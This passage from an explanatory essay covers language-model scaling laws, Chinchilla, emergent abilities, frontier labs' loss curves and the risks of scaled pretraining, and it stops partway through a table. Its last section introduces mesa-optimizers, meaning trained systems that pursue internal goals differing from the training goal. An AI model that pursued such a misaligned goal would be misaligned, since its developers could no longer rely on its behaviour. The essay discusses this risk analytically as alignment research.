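Kaplan and colleagues wanted to know what a developer gets for more compute. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss followed three simple formulas:

- With ample data and training, L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.
- With a large model and limited data, L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095.
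- With limited compute, used as efficiently as possible, L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is in petaflop-days of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

These are power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a 5% reduction. Ten times the compute reduces it by 11%. Because the exponents are small, halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

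The laws were useful because they held so steadily. The third formula held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The network's shape hardly mattered by comparison. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed only slightly. They saw no sign of the trends bending at the upper end, although they pointed out that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

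Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of a growing compute budget should go into larger models. The best number of parameters grew with compute, C, as C^0.73, and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about five and a half times as large and the training text less than twice as long. The larger share goes to model size because a large model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer of them to reach a given loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this split looks odd at first, since the exponent relating loss to data is larger than the one relating loss to parameters. Kaplan and colleagues recommended training very large models and stopping long before the models had learned all they could.

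GPT-3 followed this pattern. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, and other developers used about as many while they raised the number of parameters. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters on only 270 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

DeepMind then found that all these models were too large for the amount of text they had processed. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In their clearest experiment, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes with each. The smaller the model, the more text it could process with the same compute. For every budget, the loss was clearly lowest at a size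 between the two extremes. By comparing the best size across budgets, they found that parameters and tokens should increase at the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute OpenAI's different answer mainly to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had used the same schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through long runs. The rate was still high at those points, so the loss was worse than it would have been with a schedule designed to end there. This made short training look less effective than it was, and so made extra data look less valuable than extra parameters as budgets grew. Many of OpenAI's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best model size departs slightly from a power law as compute grows.

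Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The reported values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To test their conclusions, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The 6ND rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. (DeepMind's fuller count for Gopher is 5.76 × 10²³.) The formula gives these losses:

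| Model | Parameters | Tokens | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher's shortage of text added almost five times as much to its predicted loss as its shortage of parameters. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the predicted loss by 0.03, but its additional text lowered it by 0.09. In practice, Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on the exam questions of MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. It also beat GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. The largest budget in the nine-budget experiment was about a 190th of Gopher's compute, so training Chinchilla was a demanding test of the method.

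### The correction of 2024

With the published constants, the formula gave a best model size of about 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute, well below the 70 billion that DeepMind chose based on its other methods. Hoffmann and colleagues knew about the gap and attributed it to the slight bend in the data.

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and refitted the same formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The changes in A and B look large but partly offset the changes in the exponents. With the new constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's loss is still lower, but by about half as much as with the original constants.

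The new fit also removes the contradiction. For Gopher's compute, it gives an optimum of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's. DeepMind's formula was faulty, but its other two methods had led it to the right choice. The least certain part of the result is E, the lowest possible loss, because no experiment reaches a loss close to it. The two fits use much the same data, but their values for E differ by 0.13, more than twice the difference in loss that either gives between Gopher and Chinchilla.

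Developers remember the finding as a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why one number can serve for runs of such different sizes. Minimising the loss for a fixed budget gives a best ratio of tokens to parameters that grows as

C^((α − β)/(α + β))

and since α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero. With the corrected constants, a run with 100 times as much compute would need about 11% fewer tokens per parameter. With the original ones it would need 56% more.

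Recent models are far above 20:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 172 |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion | 175 |
| Beam (2026) | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 1,017 |

The Chinchilla rule minimises the compute used in training and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters. A company with millions of users saves money by training a smaller model for longer. The corrected formula suggests that this raises the loss very little. For K2-V2's compute, the formula gives the lowest loss, 1.924, with about 220 billion parameters and 3.9 trillion tokens. The K2 team chose a model less than a third of that size, for which the formula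 gives a loss of 1.933. These losses assume training on DeepMind's text. The formula was not designed for sparse models like Beam, so the ratio in the last row is only loosely comparable with the others.

### Planning a run before paying for it

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once. Before 2020, it had little basis for deciding how large to make that model or predicting whether the result would justify the cost. Fitting a curve to the results of small experiments gave it a way to estimate both. For GPT-3's compute of about 3,650 petaflop-days, Kaplan and colleagues' third formula, which relates loss to compute, gives a loss of roughly 1.76 on their test text. They fitted that formula to models with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

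Reflection's preparations for Beam are a current example. Its researchers trained a ladder of models with between 300 million and 6 billion active parameters, all with the same number of tokens per parameter, and fitted a curve to their losses. They tested each proposed change on the ladder and estimated how much more compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss, a figure that a company can compare directly with the price of more chips. They treated differences under 5% as noise. On web text, matching the loss they got with Reflection's own classifier for ranking web pages by quality would have taken 1.35 times as much compute with the classifier from DCLM.

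Small-scale tests can make a filter that leaves little text look better than it is, because a model trained on a small amount of text might process every page once, while the final run repeats some pages several times. Reflection reduced the text available to each small model in proportion, so that all of them repeated their data about as often as Beam would. Reflection also found that models with under 500 million active parameters gave little useful information. Beam's loss matched the forecast, on a curve covering four orders of magnitude of compute.

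Forecasts of this kind become less reliable the further they extend beyond the runs they were fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests DeepMind's formula by fitting it only to the smaller runs in a dataset and then predicting the larger ones. The formula describes the dataset well when fitted to all of it, but its predictions from the smaller runs get worse as the gap in compute widens. A lab that plans a run 100 times larger than anything it has trained is therefore taking a risk, which it often reduces by training intermediate models first. The forecast also covers only the loss, which is little guide to whether customers will notice a difference.

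### Did pretraining stall?

In late 2024, employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told several publications that their next models were falling short of expectations. The education company DeepLearning.AI summarized those reports in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, which describes all three companies as turning from pretraining to fine-tuning and to models that work through a problem in several steps. The public record seemed to fit these reports. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* noted that OpenAI had still not released GPT-5 eighteen months after GPT-4. In December, *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Lee, 2024) described a year in which the leading labs had released surprisingly strong smaller models but no big model dramatically better than its predecessors.

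The next two large models, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, seemed to confirm the suspicion. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that more compute and data no longer brought large gains, and cited Grok 3, which had produced a confident report of an earthquake in Montana that never happened. GPT-4.5 came out the same month, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 then broke with the pattern of earlier releases by using a smaller pretraining run.

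None of this contradicts the scaling laws, which predict loss. They always implied that ten times the compute would reduce loss by only about a tenth, and the press reports did not claim that losses were higher than predicted. The employees and critics were mostly discussing whether a slightly lower loss still produced a visibly better product, which it might not do even if every forecast of loss were correct.

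A smaller model also isn't evidence of a stall by itself. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* lists several other reasons for the trend. After the Chinchilla results, developers shifted compute from parameters to data. Growing demand made cheap models more valuable, and developers learned to train small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation). Better reasoning methods also made it worthwhile to generate many more tokens per answer, which is cheaper with a small model. But GPT-5 stood out for its drop in total pretraining compute, which these reasons explain less easily than a drop in parameters.

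The shortage of chips is the more convincing explanation for that. Earlier GPT models had each used around 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. By You's estimate, such a run would occupy at least 200,000 chips, and OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. OpenAI would have had to commit about half of its chips for three months while also serving users and running experiments, which You called "pretty irresponsible". The old pace could not have lasted indefinitely, however capable larger models were, because a company would have to increase its computing capacity tenfold every year to repeat the hundredfold jump every two years, and nearly fivefold every year to repeat it every three.

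The cheaper gains from reasoning also gave companies a reason to wait. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that pretraining wasn't dead but was on hold until the returns from reasoning slowed.

Grok 4 is the hardest case for this view to explain. Transformer reports that xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI tried to make up for weaker algorithms with money. He may well be right, since Chinchilla had already shown how much compute a poor training recipe can waste. But his explanation is difficult to test from outside the company, because it could be offered for almost any disappointing large run.

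The evidence from 2026 suggests that progress in pretraining paused rather than reached a limit. Beam's loss followed its scaling curve all the way, but its 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, so the result confirms the method at a scale where few people doubted it. OpenAI's published losses are more relevant to frontier models. Mowshowitz sees in them a long flat stretch that ended with GPT-5.3, as one would expect if the company had put off better pretraining and later returned to it. The losses alone do not show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better data or algorithms. You's forecast in late 2025 did not include a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, and the estimate for the largest recent runs, 5 × 10²⁶, is half of that.

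## Which abilities appear as loss falls

A lab can forecast its next model's loss fairly well, but it can't forecast the model's abilities as reliably. For example, GPT-3's loss was close to what the scaling curve implied, yet when given some worked examples, the model could do arithmetic that OpenAI's smaller models nearly always got wrong.

### Learning from the prompt

Researchers call this way of picking up a task in-context learning. Because the model's parameters stay the same, nothing carries over to the next prompt. Brown and colleagues measured how much the examples helped GPT-3 with addition:

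| Task | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |

Memorised answers can explain very little of GPT-3's success at three-digit addition. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the test problems and found 17. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

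OpenAI's next-largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time and scored below 10% on all harder arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size gives an 18% lower loss at 175 billion parameters than at 13 billion. Nobody could have predicted from that figure that three-digit addition would start to work.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified part of the mechanism, small circuits called induction heads that form inside transformers during training. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a document has mentioned "Dr Okafor" once, the next "Dr" makes "Okafor" likely. The researchers measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the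 50th. The gap widened abruptly early in training, just as the induction heads formed, and the change left a visible bump in the loss curve. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and copying a name does not explain how a model adds numbers.

### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that it is hard to decide whether to release a model when its loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. A forecast of lower loss is enough to justify the expense of a larger model, because better prediction has usually made models more useful and valuable. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the forecast doesn't show which new tasks the model will be able to do, including harmful ones.

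Even after training a model, a developer can test only for the abilities it thinks of, but users can type anything. Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3. Its developer had tuned the model for fantasy stories, but players found they could steer it to any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3. A lab in this position has strong reasons to build and release a model without fully knowing what it can do.

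One of their examples of abrupt change was GPT-3's three-digit addition. Accuracy was under 1% for models below about 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. OpenAI had no model between the two largest, so the data don't show whether accuracy jumped at some size or rose steadily over that range. The argument about release decisions holds either way, because a steep rise will also surprise a lab that makes its next model 13 times larger.

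The essayist Gwern Branwen, in the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, suggested that loss can fall smoothly even if abilities arrive suddenly, because the overall curve averages hundreds or thousands of separate S-shaped improvements. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns arithmetic, so its loss on those tokens drops from 2.3 to 0.1. Its average loss falls by 0.00022, far too little to notice. Branwen complained that forecasters extrapolated a straight line of losses without being able to name the loss at which a model could, for example, hack computers.

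### The claim of emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google, gathered many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Accuracy on these tasks stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes, then rises well above it.

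One example is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause, since GPT-3 reads only from left to right and comparing two sentences might require reading in both directions. Google's PaLM also reads from left to right, but with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, it scored above chance, so greater scale overcame what had looked like a limit of the method.

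The model size at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than two larger models, GPT-3 and a Google model with 137 billion parameters, which performed near chance. Wei and colleagues thought better training data and small differences in design might be responsible. A developer therefore can't rule out an ability from parameter count alone, even when every known model of that size or smaller lacks it.

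### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), at Stanford, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models were improving smoothly. The improvement looked sudden, they argued, because many of the researchers' tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰. A more forgiving metric is the number of wrong tokens, which averages 10 × (1 − p).

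| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Loss per token (−ln p) | Average wrong tokens | Chance all ten are right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the loss nearly halves, but the share of perfect answers rises only from 0.1% to 2.8%. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, that share jumps from 11% to 60%. On a test of only 100 questions, a model at p = 0.5 has a 91% chance of getting no answers perfectly right, and a researcher may conclude that it has no ability.

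Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens, the jumps turned into gradual improvement, and when they added more test questions, they found that the small models scored above chance. They also looked through the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench and found that over 92% involved one of two metrics, exact matching of the answer or all-or-nothing scoring of multiple-choice questions. They then produced apparent emergence on purpose in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric. Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this in an appendix to their paper, which reports that loss on several emergent tasks was already improving in models whose accuracy was still at chance.

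OpenAI used the same insight to plan GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it tracked the average logarithm of the success rate on a set of short programming problems. This average changes smoothly, unlike the raw success rate. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's result on most of these problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

### What the reply leaves standing

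A partly correct answer is often useless in practice. A program with one wrong token may not run, and an attack on a computer system either gets in or fails. The last column of the table, which rises steeply, is therefore the one that matters to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument makes this rise easier to forecast if the lab already knows the task, has a smooth metric for it and has tested a range of smaller models, but it doesn't help with abilities that nobody thought to measure.

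Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. The bump that Olsson and colleagues found is in the loss itself, although it occurs during the training of a single model rather than between models of different sizes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of several sizes at many points in training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On exam questions and school mathematics, they stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold for exam questions remained with smooth metrics. The 2.2 figure applies only to the paper's own text and tokens, but the result supports using loss instead of size to compare models trained on the same data.

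GPT-4 also showed that forecasts based on smaller models can be wrong. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it had a good expected return but lost, or a poor one but won. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and got almost every answer right.

Such forecasts are often unreliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of them. On others it jumped, fell or moved erratically. Small changes in the experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could alter the trend.

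Chance may account for some of the jumps in ability. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting point. On some tasks, most copies either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A lab that trains only one model of each size would see a sudden jump instead, at a size that depends partly on luck. Repeating this experiment with frontier models is impractical because a single training run occupies tens of thousands of chips.

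### OpenAI's loss series

Most of these experiments used small models or a handful of published ones. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published a longer record, which lists the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards and the abilities he associates with them. The probabilities in this table are e^−L, where L is the loss. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

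| Model | Log-perplexity (L) | Average probability | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | New mathematical results |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 compounds over many tokens in the same way as p¹⁰. A stretch of ten tokens with average loss became about ten times as probable, and a stretch of a hundred tokens about ten billion times as probable. These ratios do not measure mathematical ability, because they concern reproducing OpenAI's code word for word, while a theorem can be proved in many ways. They do show why a modest change in loss could matter a great deal for long pieces of work.

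Loss has begun to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, and less than five months at the later one. The later rate is based on less than a year of models, so it is a weak basis for predicting when loss will reach 0.70. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

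He also writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI labs whom Mowshowitz quotes, writes more bluntly that nobody on Earth predicted it. OpenAI matched the abilities to the losses after the fact. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is bolder because he makes it in advance, but it would be hard to prove wrong because he does not name the abilities he expects.

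Anthropic provided a second record on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's loss curve. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, the curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models. The last of these, from November, has a much lower loss and scores well above Anthropic's best released model on the company's internal measure of capability. At both labs, ability rose as loss fell, as one would expect if lower loss contributed to ability, but other parts of training were improving at the same time.

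### How well loss measures ability

Pachocki wants labs to use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on development. To do that, they would need comparable figures, but loss per token depends on how each company divides text into tokens. Suppose one model divides a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 800. Another model gives the whole file the same probability but divides it into 1,250 tokens. Its total is also 800, so its loss per token is 0.64. The second model would seem to have passed the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities, although it predicts the file no better than the first.

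Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its losses look lower. OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would be easy, which is true for the difference in tokens alone. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes and by ln 2 gives bits per byte, which is 0.29 for both models in the example. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested this unit when he reported a loss of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base. He could compare that figure directly with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had permission to use the same test text, access he described as a special case.

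A tokenizer change may also have distorted OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures are not corrected for OpenAI's move from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4 to about 200,000 in GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, so a text contains fewer of them and each is harder to predict. If the change cut the number of tokens in OpenAI's code by 5%, a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 even if the model predicted the text equally well. That difference equals about two years of progress at the slow rate, so an uncorrected change could have hidden real improvement after GPT-4 and made the curve look too flat. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

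In a post on X, Toby Ord raised the broader possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks Ord is probably wrong but accepts that he could be right, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Using the same text for every model removes some of the noise from comparisons between them, but it does not make a small sample of one company's code representative of everything a model can do.

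The choice to test on code may matter more than the size of the sample. Developers have been putting more code into their corpora, as Reflection did with Beam, and a model that trains on more code will predict code better even if it has learned little else. Some of the fall in OpenAI's losses could come from adding code to the training data. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on, and the same reasoning applies, more weakly, to comparisons between any two models with different corpora.

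For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used benchmarks instead of loss to measure progress. They combined training recipes and corpora from each year between 2019 and 2025 and compared the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The benchmarks gave noisier results than loss would have, and the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP. But if data matters this much at the frontier too, changes of corpus probably account for a good part of any lab's curve, and those changes make the curve hard to interpret.

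A low loss also does not guarantee correct answers, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For example, on ten yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.0001 once has an average loss of 0.93, while a model that gives it 0.5 every time has a loss of 0.69. The second model has the lower loss even though it is only guessing, because the penalty for a confident mistake is so heavy. Such extreme cases are unlikely to dominate an average over a large body of text, but they can matter when two models have similar losses.

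The most serious weakness is that the measure leaves out post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and then objects that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives his comparisons of OpenAI models by Anthropic's internal capability score:

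| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and they outscored models with an equal or lower loss by at least 12 points. Ranking the four models by loss alone would put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3. The scores come from a competitor's private index, but Pachocki acknowledges this gap as a weakness of his own measure.

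How much each further drop in loss matters depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach on OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. If that floor is 0.60, GPT-4 was 0.31 above it and the model that worked on open mathematics problems was 0.16 above it. A further drop to 0.69 would cut the remaining distance by 44%. If the floor is 0.30, the same drop would cut it by only 15%. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, but he does not know how near OpenAI is.

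## The arguments that scaled pretraining could be dangerous

OpenAI does not know which abilities its models will gain the next time their loss falls. Since 2019, people inside and outside the labs have argued that some of these abilities could be harmful. The harms they describe range from spam to AI systems that deceive their developers, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

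### Fluent text and cheap deception

OpenAI raised the first of these worries about its own model when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, giving malicious use as its reason for not publishing the trained model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), written mostly by OpenAI staff, listed the feared uses: fake news stories, emails that impersonate real people, and automated abuse on social media. The argument holds only if readers find the text believable and writing accounts for enough of a campaign's cost that free text leads to more or larger campaigns.

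Experiments soon supported the first premise. Kreps and McCain, two researchers at Cornell, gave three versions of GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article, had each write 20 continuations, and picked the most readable three or four from each set. Readers found the picks from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, about the same as the real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, readers often noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. In 2020, Brown and colleagues found that people asked to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

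The second premise is weaker. A person can write a false story in an hour, but getting people to read it is harder. Large platforms catch spam mostly through signs such as shared internet addresses and post timing, which don't depend on who or what wrote the text. Solaiman and colleagues watched online forums for nine months and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but hardly any with the skill to attempt it. The researchers could not see what governments or organised criminals were doing, though they knew that several governments had experimented with such models.

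Some critics also thought that secrecy would hurt the defenders. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, set out a case for release without claiming to know the right answer. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI argued that a text generator is the best detector of its own output. OpenAI's detector, built on a different model, recognised GPT-2's text with about 95% accuracy. But detection got harder as models grew, and fine-tuning the generator on Amazon reviews reduced a simpler method's accuracy from about 84% to 76%.

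Later evidence supports both sides. In a May 2024 report on covert influence operations, OpenAI described five campaigns that had used its models and concluded that the models had not noticeably increased their audiences. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and it could only count the campaigns it caught. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which almost 77,000 people discussed politics with 19 models. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and a well-chosen prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers expected further increases in model size to have smaller effects than either. The more persuasive versions also made more false claims. So the 2019 worry was reasonable, but it put too much weight on scale.

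### Hazardous knowledge in the corpus

A corpus that includes research papers, manuals and program code also includes material on pathogens and on breaking into computers. A model that predicts such text well has learned some of its content, and can explain it to someone who would never have understood the originals. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, made a version of this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said that making a biological weapon involves steps that are hard to learn from textbooks or a search engine. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that they would be able to fill in all of them within two or three years.

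Sceptics answer that the literature is already public and that reading about a procedure is different from carrying it out. Laboratory work depends on practical skills, such as keeping cells alive, that people normally learn from one another.

Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) tried to test practical knowledge with the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 difficult questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts. This result undermines the claim that models know only what textbooks contain.

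Access to language models did not clearly help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those who could use language models and 6.6% of those who had only the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, far too few to rule out a moderate effect. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

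No similar trial with the stronger models of 2026 seems to have been published. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Amodei's forecast therefore looks roughly right about knowledge but unproven about whether an untrained person could make a weapon.

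The practical-skills objection is weak for computer attacks, because the work consists entirely of reading and writing text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models succeeded at about 50% of apprentice-level security tasks, up from around 10% in early 2024, and described the first model to complete a task that would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. By September 2026, OpenAI had given one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, its highest cyber rating. Few people now dispute that models have these skills, but how much of them comes from hazardous text in the corpus is still an open question. Researchers can test that by removing the text and training again.

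### Systems with aims of their own

Both of these arguments assume a person with bad intentions, so neither requires the model to have goals of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described a danger that doesn't require a malicious user. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that had warned about advanced AI for years, supported the work.

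The arguments started from the difference between what training selects for and what the trained system pursues. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The program may learn to go to doors or to red things, and either would score perfectly in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program that learned to go to red things will head skilfully for the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that searches for ways to achieve an internal goal, and "inner alignment" for the task of making that goal match the training goal.

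Most networks need not contain any such search. A simple model in the paper explains when training might favour one. Let P be the total effort that training can spend, N the number of different situations the system must handle, and x the amount of search the system does for itself in each. Learning to search that well costs f(x), and the rest of the effort goes into preparing fixed responses, spread over all N situations. The total effort applied to each situation is

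(P − f(x))/N + x

Take P = 10,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x². These are the best values:

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
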